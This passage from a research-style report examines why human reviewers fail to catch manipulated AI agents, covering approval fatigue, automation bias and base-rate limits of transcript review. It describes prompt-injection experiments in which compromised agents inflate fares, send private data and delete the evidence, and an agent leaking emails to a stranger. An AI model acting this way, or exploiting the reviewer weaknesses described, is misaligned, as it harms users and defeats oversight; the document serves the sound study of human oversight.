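*Mind-wandering increases in frequency over time during task performance* (2025), a meta-analysis covering more than 10,000 people, confirms that minds wander more as a task goes on. That fits the underload account, but exhausted people might also daydream more. In their review of recent work, *Advances in vigilance research*, Lupiáñez, Luna and Smilek (2026) describe experiments in which people who were more motivated or interested declined less, which is hard to explain if resources simply run out. They conclude that no single theory explains the decrement. The meta-analyses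 therefore give good evidence that attention declines and that the size of the decline depends on the task, but they don't settle the cause.

### From clocks to transcripts

Reading a transcript takes more thought than watching a pointer, and the vigilance decrement is less consistent in tasks that require judgement. In *Computational Modeling Reveals Minimal Vigilance Changes in a Cognitive Monitoring Task*, Gyles, Yamani and McCarley showed people four three-digit numbers at a time, for a second and a half, and asked whether the numbers came from a set with a normal average or an unusual one. One display in five came from the unusual set. People's attention lapsed more often in the last four minutes than in the first four, but they also estimated the average more precisely. These changes partly cancelled out, so the overall effect was modest.

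Gyles and colleagues call earlier results from such tasks "wildly inconsistent", and in one experiment detection improved over time. Mackworth's half-hour figure may therefore not apply to people who read transcripts.

Watching an agent live is closer to the clock test, because events arrive at the agent's speed and most need no response. *Relationship of Event-Related Potentials to the Vigilance Decrement* lists air traffic control, airport baggage screening and security camera monitoring among the real jobs in which researchers have found that vigilance declines over time. An organisation that asks someone to watch an agent for an afternoon should expect the same decline.

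With live approval, the agent stops and waits, so the reviewer can't miss the request by looking away, but they can still click "approve" without reading it.

### One dangerous command among many harmless ones

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports the largest test of live approval. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, used to ask its user for permission by default before it ran a command or changed a file. In August 2026 Anthropic began replacing those requests with "auto mode", in which a second AI model checks each action and blocks the risky ones. The test compared this check with human approval.

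Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor for a coding study. They worked in a test environment and knew they were being evaluated, but not what the study measured. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. The command never ran, so approving it did no harm.

143 testers (13.6%) blocked the command. The automated check blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands (89%). Testers blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session, but about 5% of those after 50 or more requests. The automated check did equally well throughout the session.

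Anthropic also reports that the check blocked 800 commands that testers approved, and that testers blocked 6 that the check allowed. The rest of the table follows from those figures:

| | Check blocked it | Check allowed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked it | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

The testers blocked only 6 of the 116 commands that the software missed. They would have blocked about 16 if their mistakes had been unrelated to the software's. Requiring both to approve each command would have raised the share of blocked commands only from 89.0% to 89.6%.

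#### How much weight the result can bear

Anthropic published these figures to explain why it was making auto mode the default, so it had an interest in human approval looking poor. The testers also had nothing to lose by approving a bad command and may have assumed that the test environment was safe, whereas a developer who approves one on their own computer might lose a week's work. On the other hand, people who know they are being evaluated may take more care than usual.

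The drop from 17% to 5% may not be entirely due to fatigue. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the two figures come from different people. Someone who approves requests without reading them will get through more of them in a session, so the testers who reached 50 requests may have included more people who were careless from the start. Anthropic doesn't say how the researchers chose when to make the swap, so this difference between testers could explain some of the drop.

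Anthropic also doesn't report how often the testers refused harmless requests. Real users of Claude Code reject about 3% of permission requests. If the testers refused harmless requests at a similar rate, after 50 requests they were hardly more likely to refuse a dangerous command than a harmless one.

The experiment's 13.6% hit rate may be optimistic for slow manipulation, because a clearly dangerous command should be easier to catch than a series of reasonable-looking steps. But the testers were busy with a coding task that the requests kept interrupting, so someone whose only job is to review might do much better.

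There is some evidence on how well people handle repeated approvals. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) asked 113 people without a software background to supervise an agent through a simulated day of email, purchases and similar tasks. The agent attempted 18 actions, 7 of which went beyond what the user had asked for. Yan's figures imply that people who had to approve or reject each action individually blocked about 60% of those seven.

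That is more than four times the rate in Anthropic's study, though the two aren't directly comparable. Yan's participants had nothing else to do and only 18 requests to answer, and more than a third of the actions were out of bounds, which gave them good reason to stay suspicious. They had also judged examples of these kinds of action before the simulated day began. Few reviewers of a working agent will have all these advantages.

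### Why people question plans more than commands

In Anthropic's records of real use, users approve 97% of permission requests for single actions but reject 39% of the plans Claude Code presents for tasks.

The 97% approval rate doesn't by itself show carelessness, because a perfect reviewer would also approve 97% of requests if 97% were harmless. Users' settings are better evidence. By June 2026, 62% of users had at some point turned off permission requests or told Claude Code to stop asking about shell commands, which can do almost anything on a computer. A quarter of interactive sessions began with permission checks switched off, so nobody was reviewing individual actions in those sessions.

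Plans get more attention partly because people can understand them. A plan describes in ordinary language what the agent intends to do, whereas a permission request often shows a single line of code. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) notes that the most informative displays usually accompany plans and file edits, and that the far more common requests to run a command show the least information.

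*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 incident reports. In 80 of them, the user had approved actions automatically, often because the alternative was to answer hundreds of requests in a session. In 31, uninformative requests played a part. The paper gives the example of a request to run a file called setup.py. The request looks routine, but the file could contain any instructions, and the user sees the command without seeing what it will do to their files.

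People also have a stronger personal interest in the plan. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 203 developers who use coding agents. When asked what makes them step in, 65% said that the agent had misunderstood the task or was heading in the wrong direction, which was the most common answer. Only 34% mentioned a risky or destructive command. A bad plan keeps users from getting what they want, so they have a reason to read it apart from safety.

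For the same reason, the 39% figure doesn't measure how often users catch harmful plans. Many of the rejected plans were probably harmless ones the user didn't like. A plan also usually comes too early in a task to reveal slow manipulation. Asking the agent for a new plan periodically might extend some of that attention to later stages, provided the plan accurately describes what the agent will do next.

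### What people who supervise agents report

Developers who review an agent's code carefully can still approve its actions carelessly. In Wu and colleagues' survey, 61% of developers who said they carefully reviewed most or all of an agent's code also said they often approved at least one type of action without looking closely. Among the other developers it was 67%, and the difference was not statistically significant. Reading the code carefully wouldn't make up for this, because an agent can delete data or read a password without leaving a trace in the code it writes.

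Knowing about the dangers didn't seem to make developers review more carefully. Of the developers who had heard of a security or privacy problem involving agents, 70% often approved some actions without close review, compared with 43% of those who hadn't. The gap remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents, which matters because heavy users may both hear about more problems and approve more requests. Developers who gave their agents more freedom were also more likely to approve actions without close review, and they didn't compensate with extra safeguards.

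Only 20% of the developers logged or audited their agents' actions. The rest would have trouble checking later what they had approved in a hurry.

In another survey, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, asked 107 software practitioners how they handle permission requests. Respondents could choose more than one answer, and 47.7% said they read the requests carefully, 33.6% said they skimmed them, and 20.6% said they approved them by default. One interviewee said that reading everything defeats the purpose of a faster tool, because "every 10 seconds I have to click something".

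Most of Salerno and colleagues' respondents said they look harder at requests to write or delete files or to gain extra privileges (76.6%), and at requests they didn't expect (63.6%). This extra scrutiny should catch many accidents, but it would work less well against someone who leads the reviewer to expect each step, including the harmful one.

These surveys record what people say they do, and people who approve without thinking may not remember doing it. Neither sample was representative. One person interviewed for *Looks Fine to Me* said that even a long interaction with an AI could be mindless, so frequent clicks and replies don't show that a person was reading.

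#### Tiredness from supervising

Supervising an agent can be tiring even when the agent saves work. In Wu and colleagues' survey, 83% of developers said agents had reduced their workload. But 63% found at least five of ten supervision activities, such as keeping track of changes across files and sessions, very or extremely demanding. Half of the developers reported both.

*When Using AI Leads to "Brain Fry"* (Bedard, Kropp and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 1,488 American workers which suggests that the problem extends beyond programming. It defines "brain fry" as mental fatigue from using or overseeing AI beyond one's capacity. According to Axios' *AI overuse could spark "brain fry," new research finds* (2026), 14% of the workers who used AI said they had experienced it, and those who oversaw several agents or used several tools were most at risk. Fortune (2026) reports that people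 whose work with AI needed a lot of oversight had 12% more mental fatigue and 19% more information overload.

The survey can't show that oversight caused the fatigue, since people with demanding jobs may also have more AI to oversee. It also didn't test whether tired people missed more of an agent's mistakes, although Bedard and colleagues link the fatigue to more errors at work in general.

### People who review for a living

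Content moderators and security analysts do work more like a full-time transcript reviewer's. Moderators judge one post after another, and the distressing ones add to the strain. Security analysts go through automated alerts, most of which turn out to be harmless. They often complain of alert fatigue, a growing reluctance to investigate the next alert, much like the nurses in Brandwine's comparison.

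Research on content moderators and security analysts has concentrated on stress, burnout and workload. Those are good reasons to limit hours, but an employer can't use them to estimate how many harmful posts or real attacks people miss late in a shift. Transcript reviewers would face false alarms, as analysts do. They would avoid most of the distressing material that moderators see, but would usually have longer and more varied material to read.

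Programmers who review code from AI agents have left a better record, because much of their work is public. In *Habituation at the Gate*, Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) studied 11,429 reviews from about seven months of 2025, by 400 people who had each reviewed at least ten changes that agents proposed to projects on GitHub. Yu and colleagues divided each person's reviews, in order, into ten equal groups. Reviewers approved 27.9% of changes in the earliest group and 42.4% in the latest. The number of comments they wrote on the code fell by 22%.

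This built up over weeks and months, so it can't be tiredness within a session. Yu and colleagues think habit is the most likely explanation. Approval of changes written by people fell in the same projects over the same period, so reviewers weren't becoming more lenient in general. The agents' changes weren't getting smaller either.

But the agents may have been getting better. All four main agents in the data received updates during 2025, and better code would deserve more approvals. Yu and colleagues answer that a reviewer's experience predicted approval better than the date did, and that reviewers who approved more also commented less. However, reviewers gain experience over time, so the effects of experience and date are hard to separate, and better code gives reviewers less to comment on. Without an independent measure of the code's quality, nobody can tell how much of the change in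 approvals was a mistake.

The typical wait for a reviewer's response also rose from 3.9 hours to 13.5. Yu and colleagues suspect that the changes were sitting in a growing backlog. If so, some reviewers may have been approving quickly because they were behind, and extra staff would help them more than advice about habits.

In Salerno and colleagues' survey, 33.6% of people said they had become less careful with permission requests over time. A habit like this could be worse than tiredness when the manipulation is slow. If the manipulator waits a day, a tired reviewer has time to recover, but another day of approving harmless requests could make a careless reviewer's habit stronger.

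### Which remedies anyone has tested

Breaks have the best evidence for slowing the decline in detection. Besides Mackworth's half-hour rest, Klein and Feltmate describe a 1958 experiment in which the detection rate fell much less for people who stopped for 30 seconds every five minutes than for people who worked without interruption. Telling people how well they are doing also reduces or removes the decline. All of this evidence comes from laboratory tasks like Mackworth's clock. Anthropic could have given some of its testers a break after 40 requests to see whether they then caught more, but its report mentions no such test.

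Rotating reviewers is a common suggestion for countering habits that build up over months. Yu and colleagues and Mitchell and colleagues both recommend it, but neither group tested it. Yu and colleagues' data suggest that moving a reviewer from one agent to another might not be enough. Among people who reviewed code from more than one agent, approval rose by about nine or ten percentage points for each of the three agents with the most data. The samples were small, but if reviewers carry the habit from one agent to the next, rotation would need to move them to different work altogether.

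Organisations can also cut the number of requests by running an agent in a sandbox, a closed-off area where it can do little damage. Sandboxing reduced Claude Code's permission requests by 84%, according to Anthropic figures cited in *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem*. This doesn't show whether people read the remaining requests more carefully.

In Yan's experiment, a system with fewer requests did not protect people better. One group of participants set standing rules before the simulated day began, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action, such as spending money or deleting something. This cut the average number of requests from 18.0 to 10.9, but these participants blocked 20.1 percentage points less of the agent's overreach than people who decided on each action individually.

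Participants chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, so they still had to make most decisions during the day. They personally approved 133 of the 148 actions that went too far and still ran, so few of those actions resulted from the rules alone. Yan's result shows that fewer requests don't automatically make people careful, but it doesn't show that fewer requests make people careless, because the two systems also differed in other ways.

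"Never" rules would have stopped those actions without relying on anyone's attention, no matter how many requests had come before. But in three of the four categories, they would also have blocked actions the user needed, such as a requested purchase.

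## Whether reviewers trust the agent too much

A reviewer can read every line of a request and still approve it because the agent is usually right. This is automation bias, which differs from the inattention of someone who clicks "approve" without reading. The two look the same in an approval log, and Anthropic's testers may have let dangerous commands through for both reasons.

Automation bias leads to two kinds of error. In an error of omission, a person misses a problem because the system didn't flag it. In an error of commission, a person follows wrong advice from the system. For example, if an agent reports that a task went smoothly, the reviewer may not look for trouble. If it asks to delete a file and gives a reason, the reviewer may accept the reason.

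### Radiologists and wrong advice

The clearest measurements come from medicine, where researchers know the right answer. *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023) reports an experiment in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale of how suspicious an image looks. With each mammogram, they saw a suggested rating that they believed came from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust them. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong.

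| Radiologists | Rated correctly when the suggestion was right | Rated correctly when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Even very experienced radiologists misjudged more than half of the 12 mammograms that came with wrong advice. But nobody rated the mammograms without suggestions, so the 37-point gap between their accuracy with right and wrong advice combines the help from one with the harm from the other. If they would have got 70% right on their own, wrong advice lowered their accuracy by about 25 percentage points. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of how AI affects doctors' diagnoses, adds that the suggestions were wrong far more often than those of systems in clinical use and that the ratings affected no patients.

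In *Automation bias in action*, Taib, Partridge and colleagues (2026) measured errors of omission and did include unaided readings. Ten breast-screening readers from Britain's National Health Service, with a median of 14 years' experience, read 60 cases without AI and then again with it six weeks later. On the 14 cancers that the AI missed, the typical reader's detection rate fell from 71% without AI to 39% with it.

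False flags didn't mislead the same readers. On 14 cases that the AI wrongly marked as suspicious, the share they correctly cleared rose from 21% to 39%. Both changes could mean that readers had become less willing to call anything cancer in the second round, so the AI's failure to flag the cancers may not explain the whole fall. Errors of omission are still a concern when reviewing agents, because an agent that accepts each small step as reasonable is unlikely to flag it.

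Experience may protect people better in some tasks than in others. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers looked for aneurysms, which are bulges in the brain's blood vessels. When the AI marked an aneurysm that wasn't there, inexperienced readers called the scan unremarkable in 23% of readings, down from 63% without AI. Very experienced readers did so in 63% of readings with or without AI. Each experience level had only three readers, so this is weak evidence that experts are immune.

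People may also trust human advisers too much. Sánchez describes an experiment in which doctors received the same wrong advice from either an AI or a supposed human expert, and their accuracy fell by a similar amount in both cases.

### Working with a compromised agent

In *Are You Sure?*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) tested whether people notice that an attacker has compromised the agent they are using. They recruited 303 people online and gave each three of nine tasks, such as choosing a job candidate or answering email. Every task contained an attack. In one, hidden instructions made the agent add $10 to a ride-hailing company's fare so that its competitor looked cheaper. In another, an attacker's email made the agent send private information and then delete the email and its reply. A third attack made the agent report a dangerously high depression score for a patient who wasn't severely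 depressed.

Participants received one of three warnings. Some saw a notice at the start about possible risks, and others saw a small reminder beside every response. The rest got an alert that interrupted them when the agent produced suspicious output, and they had to acknowledge it before continuing. After each task, participants said whether they had noticed anything "unusual or questionable" in the agent's output.

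| Warning | Noticed something odd |
|---|---|
| Notice at the start | 8.6% |
| Reminder beside every response | 20.0% |
| Interrupting alert | 25.0% |

These figures seem to be shares of tasks, not of people, since they match counts of 47 in 549 tasks, 36 in 180 and 45 in 180. The researchers counted 85 of the 303 participants (28%) as having noticed an attack, presumably in at least one of their three tasks.

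#### Noticing something and knowing what it is

Li and colleagues counted "unsure" answers as noticing. They counted an attack as identified only if the participant also described how it worked. Just 2.7% did so with the notice at the start, and the figure appears to be 17.2% with the interrupting alert.

A reviewer's hit rate would probably fall between the two measures. Someone who sees a strange fare can check it without knowing that an attacker rewrote a booking tool's description. But a vague feeling that something is odd helps only if the person acts on it, and the noticing rate doesn't measure how often people stopped the agent.

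We also don't know the false-alarm rate, because every task included an attack. An alert about suspicious output could prompt people to answer "unsure" whether or not they had seen anything wrong. Even so, people who got the alert reported nothing odd in three-quarters of tasks.

The rates were low partly because some attacks left little visible evidence. Participants couldn't spot the inflated fare without looking up the real one, and the agent had deleted the emails that would have exposed the theft. A reviewer with the full transcript could have found both more easily. The participants were also users trying to finish a task, and only 24% of those who got the notice at the start recalled seeing it. The attacks used hidden instructions and tampered tools rather than gradual persuasion, so the experiment is better evidence about trust in a compromised agent than about reading a manipulated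 conversation.

#### Whether technical experts did worse

Li and colleagues report an "Expert's Paradox", in which people with technical jobs noticed less than everyone else. The gap appeared with all three warnings (6.8% against 9.6%, 18.4% against 21.5%, and 22.2% against 26.5%), but the researchers give no significance test for it.

The percentages and group sizes imply that technical experts noticed something in 44 of 357 tasks and other participants in 84 of 552. After adjusting for which warning people received, a gap at least this large would arise by chance about one time in six if both groups were equally good. This calculation treats each person's three tasks as independent, which makes the evidence look stronger than it is. The researchers also steered programming tasks towards people with relevant experience, so the two groups didn't face the same mix of attacks.

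The claim that experts are worse therefore lacks firm statistical support. In the most dramatic comparison, no technical experts noticed a malicious software package but 8.1% of other people did, and this difference seems to rest on about three people. People with a master's degree or doctorate noticed significantly less often than people without one (4.6% against 10.7%), but a degree is not the same as skill at the task.

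### Programmers who checked and still missed the fault

Besides its interviews, *Looks Fine to Me* reports an experiment in which technical skill seemed to help. Each of 36 programmers completed six short tasks with a coding agent. The agent's code was correct in two tasks, visibly failed the supplied tests in two, and passed those tests but contained a silent defect in the other two. The researchers had told participants that the tests covered only basic functions.

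Participants fixed 28 of the 71 silent defects for which the researchers had results. For 34 of the 43 they missed (79%), they rated their confidence that the code met every requirement at 4 or 5 out of 5. Advanced programmers fixed 57% of the defects, intermediate programmers 39% and beginners 17%, but the study included only seven advanced programmers and six beginners.

Most participants checked the code. In only six of the 71 cases, they relied on the supplied tests alone. In another 23, their checks were too general to reveal much, such as rerunning the supplied example or asking the agent to review its own work. One silent defect, for example, made a billing program ignore refunds. Entering a charge and an equal refund could expose it, because the balance should then be zero, but rerunning the supplied example might not. In five cases, participants produced evidence of the defect but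 didn't recognise what it meant.

Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 experienced developers for *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* and found a similar shortcut, in which developers treated passing tests as a guarantee that the code was correct. Reviewers of other agents could likewise treat a finished task as proof that the agent did nothing wrong. If the agent has booked the venue and sent the invitations, they may not ask who else received the guest list.

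A visible failure seemed to make participants more careful, but only briefly. They fixed 12 of the 24 silent defects that came straight after a visible failure, but only 1 of the 11 that came after they had completed one task with correct code in between. The researchers call this suggestive because the 11 later cases came from only six people. If the pattern holds, a manipulator who alarms the reviewer with a clumsy request may only need to let the agent do something ordinary before trying again.

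### Supervising an agent on manipulative websites

Tang and colleagues' experiment with manipulative web pages offers limited support for human oversight. Their 22 participants did eight tasks by themselves and supervised Operator, an OpenAI agent, on eight others. They supervised by watching a recording of Operator, which they could pause, or skip if they disagreed with what it was doing. Supervisors avoided the manipulation more often than people working alone for 10 of the 16 designs, equally often for four, and less often for two. Only about 11 people faced each design in each condition, so one person could account for some of these differences.

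Much of the improvement may have come from Operator. When Tang and colleagues tested it without a supervisor, it avoided 11 of the designs and stopped to ask the user about the other five. When people supervised it, they avoided the manipulation at least 90% of the time on those 11 designs, but only 25% to 82% of the time on the other five. On four of those five, supervisors still did better than people working alone, perhaps because Operator's question drew their attention to the choice.

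People also noticed manipulation less often while supervising the agent. They reported noticing none in 66% of cases, compared with 59% when they worked alone. Several looked only at the product the agent had picked. One said that the agent had clicked on something and added, "I did not even see other ones."

Participants often avoided manipulation without recognising it, by stopping the agent when it did something unexpected, such as accepting terms and conditions without scrolling through them. But they lost nothing by stopping a recording, and every website contained a manipulative design, so we can't tell from this experiment how often they would have stopped a harmless task.

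### Why a manipulated agent is a hard case

The radiologists saw wrong ratings with no reasons attached. An agent usually gives reasons, and if someone has manipulated it, those reasons may come from the manipulator.

If Ash had asked its owner, Chris, to approve the edit to its memory, it could have misled him without lying. It could have reported its real reasons, so a reviewer looking for signs of deception might have found none. Chris would have heard Alex's version of events in calmer language, from an agent he was used to trusting.

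A reviewer who has seen an agent handle 500 ordinary requests correctly has good reason to trust it with the next ordinary request, but little evidence of how it behaves when someone is trying to steer it. One student in Li and colleagues' experiment checked whether the first few things matched, and "if they did I trusted the bot." A reviewer who did the same could miss slow manipulation, because the first few things usually do match.

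Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) give some evidence in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* that reviewers accept an agent's account of its work. They ran three studies, each with 12 people, of how users check an agent that browses the web. One participant read in the agent's log that it had added three items to a shopping cart and believed this, although the agent had added only two. Participants who accepted a wrong answer often justified this by saying the agent had followed a "reasonable" process.

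Clearer explanations didn't solve the problem. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues compared three displays, and people found the fewest errors with a flowchart of the agent's process. They then designed an interface that listed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. People found errors faster with it, but their accuracy hardly improved, and when they missed an error they were more confident that the agent was right. The studies were small and nobody had manipulated the agent. But a manipulator who works in small steps is trying to make the agent's process look reasonable, so reviewers who judge the process could be even easier to mislead.

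Asking the agent to check itself, as some of the programmers did, probably won't help much either. An agent that still has the manipulator's messages in its conversation is likely to judge its actions by the same false premises. A reviewer could read the list of files it changed and people it emailed before reading its explanation, because the list is harder for the manipulator to distort. Even forming an opinion first isn't a reliable safeguard. Doctors who did so in Schlicker and colleagues' experiment still changed right answers to wrong ones.

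### What makes people less trusting

Automation bias varies with how people work and what they have experienced. In Li and colleagues' experiment, people noticed something odd more than twice as often with the reminder or the interrupting alert as with the notice at the start. That difference is too large to attribute to chance, but the difference between the reminder and the alert could be due to chance. These results need caution because the paper describes three randomly assigned groups of about 100 people, while its results table lists groups of 183, 60 and 60.

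The alert helped most when people could easily check the output. For cover letters, 6.3% of people noticed something odd with the notice at the start and 40% did with the alert. For web searches, the figures were 9.8% and 50%. The differences were smaller for email (9.3% and 15%) and travel (7.9% and 15%). Only about 20 people got the alert in each task, so 15% means about three people. Slow manipulation is probably more like the email task, because a reviewer who gets a warning may still have to read back through hours of conversation to check whether anything is wrong.

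Warnings can also increase trust. Participants who saw one of the stronger warnings and still missed the attack often said they trusted AI more afterwards. One said the alert "improved my overall sense of safety". A reviewer who thinks this way may take the absence of an alert as proof that nothing is wrong, which would lead to more errors of omission.

There is some evidence that sceptical people notice more attacks. Participants who noticed an attack had slightly less initial trust in AI than those who didn't (3.68 against 3.96 on a five-point scale). But in another analysis by Li and colleagues, initial trust made almost no difference. People who said they had distrusted the output during a task noticed something odd 23% of the time, compared with 7% for the rest. Participants reported this distrust after the task, so noticing something odd may have caused it.

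The evidence more consistently links prior bad experience with AI to greater vigilance. People who had experienced or heard of problems with AI, or weren't sure whether they had, noticed something odd in 9.5% of tasks, compared with 5.0% for people who hadn't. One software practitioner interviewed by Salerno and colleagues had become more cautious after reading "horror stories" about agents.

Seeing their own mistakes may have helped the programmers in *Looks Fine to Me* fix more silent defects. After three tasks, the researchers showed them which of their solutions had failed. The programmers fixed 27.8% of silent defects in the first three tasks and 51.4% in the next three. They didn't check more often, but their checks seemed to suit the task better. Practice could explain some of the improvement, because there was no comparison group that continued without seeing its results.

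General training looks less promising, although the evidence is thin. Sánchez describes a trial with 44 doctors who had completed a 20-hour course on AI. Wrong suggestions from a language model still made their diagnostic reasoning less accurate. The trial had no untrained doctors for comparison, so the course may have reduced the harm without preventing it.

In a press release from RSNA, the Radiological Society of North America, Dratsch suggested teaching people how a system reasons, making them feel accountable for their decisions, and showing them the probability of each output. Showing probabilities might help a radiologist spot a doubtful suggestion, but it would be less help to someone reviewing a manipulated agent, which may report high confidence in a conclusion the manipulator talked it into.

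## How rarity and volume limit what review can catch

Even an alert reviewer who doesn't trust the agent too much can miss most slow manipulation, because there is a lot to read and very little of it contains anything wrong. The worked example below shows how much this matters, but all its figures are assumptions because there seem to be no reliable public figures for how often people manipulate working agents.

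Suppose a company's agents complete 10,000 long sessions a week, and 10 of them involve manipulation. Reviewers read every transcript, correctly flagging 60% of the manipulated sessions and wrongly flagging 5% of the rest.

| | Flagged | Passed as fine | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manipulated | 6 | 4 | 10 |
| Harmless | about 500 | about 9,490 | 9,990 |

Only about 1 in 84 flagged transcripts contains manipulation. Before review, the odds that a transcript contains manipulation are 10 to 9,990. Reviewers are 12 times as likely to flag a manipulated transcript as a harmless one, so a flag multiplies those odds by 12, to about 1 to 83.

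Even with more skilful reviewers, most flags would still be false alarms. The two coders who looked for manipulative chatbot replies in the Paris trip study caught 88% of them and wrongly flagged 2% of the other replies. If reviewers did as well on whole transcripts, about 1 flag in 24 would be right. If they did only as well as people judging lies, who label 47% of lies and 39% of truths as lies, 1 flag in 830 would be right.

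Security agencies have the same problem when they screen staff with polygraphs (lie detectors). Fienberg (2002), in *The Polygraph and Lie Detection*, imagined an agency testing 10,000 employees, 10 of them spies. A test sensitive enough to catch eight of the spies would fail about 1,600 people, nearly all of them innocent. Fienberg chaired the committee behind the National Research Council's *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003), which calculates that the proportion of failures who are guilty depends far more on how many guilty people are in the group than on the test's accuracy. With a moderately accurate test, 81% of those who fail are guilty if half the people tested are guilty, but only about 0.4% are if 1 in 1,000 is guilty.

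A reviewer's pass is also weak evidence that a transcript is free of manipulation. In the agent example, a pass lowers the chance of manipulation from 1 in 1,000 to about 1 in 2,400. The National Research Council found that many officials regarded anyone who passed a polygraph as cleared of suspicion, and warned them not to relax other precautions on that basis.

### How long the reading takes

Brysbaert (2024), in *How many words do we read per minute?*, combined 190 studies and estimated that adults silently read English non-fiction at an average of 238 words a minute. At 240 words a minute, a 50,000-word transcript takes about three and a half hours to read. Reading all 10,000 transcripts each week would take about 34,700 hours, which would require roughly 870 people reading for 40 hours each without a break. Commands and log files are probably slower to read than prose, though reviewers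 could skim repetitive parts.

The number of reviewers needed depends heavily on transcript length. If 10,000 weekly transcripts averaged 5,000 words each, 87 people could read them all. But some companies have far more sessions. IT Brief UK reports that OpenAI monitored tens of millions of its own coding agents' sessions over five months, which is at least 40 times as many per week. Software screened them first, and about 1,000 conversations triggered alerts that went to people.

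The company in the example would also have to check its 506 flags. This would take another 44 people if each flag needed a second full reading, but only three or four if a 15-minute phone call could settle it. A process in which 83 out of 84 flags are wrong can therefore be practical, provided reviewers have a quick way to check each flag.

Reading a random 1% of transcripts, or 100, would take only about nine people. The sample would include a manipulated transcript about once every ten weeks, and reviewers who detect 60% of them would catch one about every 17 weeks. Three catches a year are too few to show whether manipulation is becoming more common. Still, only 1 in 84 flags would be correct, because sampling removes true cases and false alarms in the same proportion.

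### Reviewing only sessions with irreversible actions

A company could instead read only the sessions in which the agent did something it can't undo. Such actions seem to be rare. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examines nearly a million tool calls (single uses of a tool by an agent) and estimates that 0.8% were irreversible actions, such as sending an email to a customer.

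The share of sessions that contain an irreversible action must be higher than the share of tool calls that are irreversible, because one session can include many calls. If each session had 100 calls and the irreversible ones were scattered at random, 55% of sessions would contain at least one. Irreversible calls probably cluster in certain kinds of work, so the real share could be much lower. The table shows the result of reviewing 55% or 5% of sessions, assuming that the reviewed sessions include 8 of the 10 manipulated ones.

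| Sessions read each week | Full-time readers | Manipulated sessions caught | False alarms | Correct flags |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 10,000 | 870 | 6 | 500 | 1 in 84 |
| 5,500 with an irreversible action | 480 | 4.8 | 275 | 1 in 58 |
| 500 with an irreversible action | 43 | 4.8 | 25 | 1 in 6 |
| 100 at random | 9 | 0.06 | 5 | 1 in 84 |

By reading 500 sessions, reviewers catch most of what they would catch by reading everything, with a twentieth of the work. This assumes that manipulated sessions are much more likely than others to include an irreversible action. If they were no more likely, those 500 sessions would contain one manipulated session every two weeks, and the share of correct flags would fall back to 1 in 84.

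The assumption is plausible for theft and sabotage, but a simple list of irreversible actions could miss other harms. When Ash gave a stranger the text of nine emails, it only read some messages and wrote a reply in a chat. Most people wouldn't list either action as irreversible, yet nobody can take back what the stranger learned. The manipulator can also prepare in one session and get the irreversible action in another, as the researcher could have done with Ash's constitution.

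The model's developer may be unable to do this kind of review. Anthropic had to analyse these tool calls in isolation because it can't reliably link requests from its business customers into sessions. The company that runs the agent would have to keep the full transcripts and choose which ones to read.

### Telling cases apart and being ready to flag

So far, we have assumed that the hit rate and false-alarm rate are fixed. In practice, a reviewer can raise or lower both by becoming more or less suspicious. Signal detection theory, a mathematical account of decisions under uncertain evidence, separates this readiness to flag from the ability to tell manipulative and ordinary conversations apart.

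Suppose every transcript leaves the reviewer with some degree of suspicion. Manipulated transcripts look more suspicious on average, but some harmless ones look worse than some manipulated ones. Sensitivity is the distance between the two averages, measured in standard deviations. The criterion is how suspicious a transcript must look before the reviewer flags it. If suspicion follows a normal curve with the same spread in both groups, then

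*d*′ = *z*(hit rate) − *z*(false-alarm rate)

where *d*′ is sensitivity and *z* converts a rate into a position on the normal curve. For a hit rate of 60% and a false-alarm rate of 5%, *d*′ is 0.25 − (−1.64), or about 1.9. Doctors use the word differently. As Wolfe (2016), in *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception*, points out, "sensitivity" in medicine means the hit rate.

Here are the weekly results for reviewers who all have a sensitivity of 1.9 but use different criteria:

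| Hit rate | Manipulated sessions caught | False alarms | Correct flags |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 9 | about 2,700 | 1 in 300 |
| 60% | 6 | about 500 | 1 in 84 |
| 30% | 3 | about 77 | 1 in 27 |
| 10% | 1 | about 7 | 1 in 8 |

Changing the criterion only trades one kind of error for the other. In Fienberg's polygraph example, cutting the number of innocent people who fail from 1,600 to about 40 also cuts the number of spies caught from eight to two. The sensitivity in that example is about 1.8, which the National Research Council considers better than real polygraph screening could achieve. An assumed hit rate of 60% with 5% false alarms is therefore fairly generous to the reviewers.

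Measuring sensitivity also shows whether training has worked. In the invented example near the start, the reviewer's hit rate and false-alarm rate both rose after a training course. Their sensitivity fell from 1.96 to 1.81, so the course only taught them to flag more.

The best criterion depends on what each error costs. Suppose a false alarm costs the company €200 and a missed manipulation costs €20,000. With 999 harmless sessions for every manipulated one, reviewers should flag a transcript only if evidence like it is at least ten times as common in manipulated transcripts as in harmless ones (999 × 200 ÷ 20,000). If a miss cost €2 million, much weaker evidence would be enough. Few reviewers will do this calculation, but there is good evidence that rarity changes their criterion anyway.

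### Why people miss rare targets

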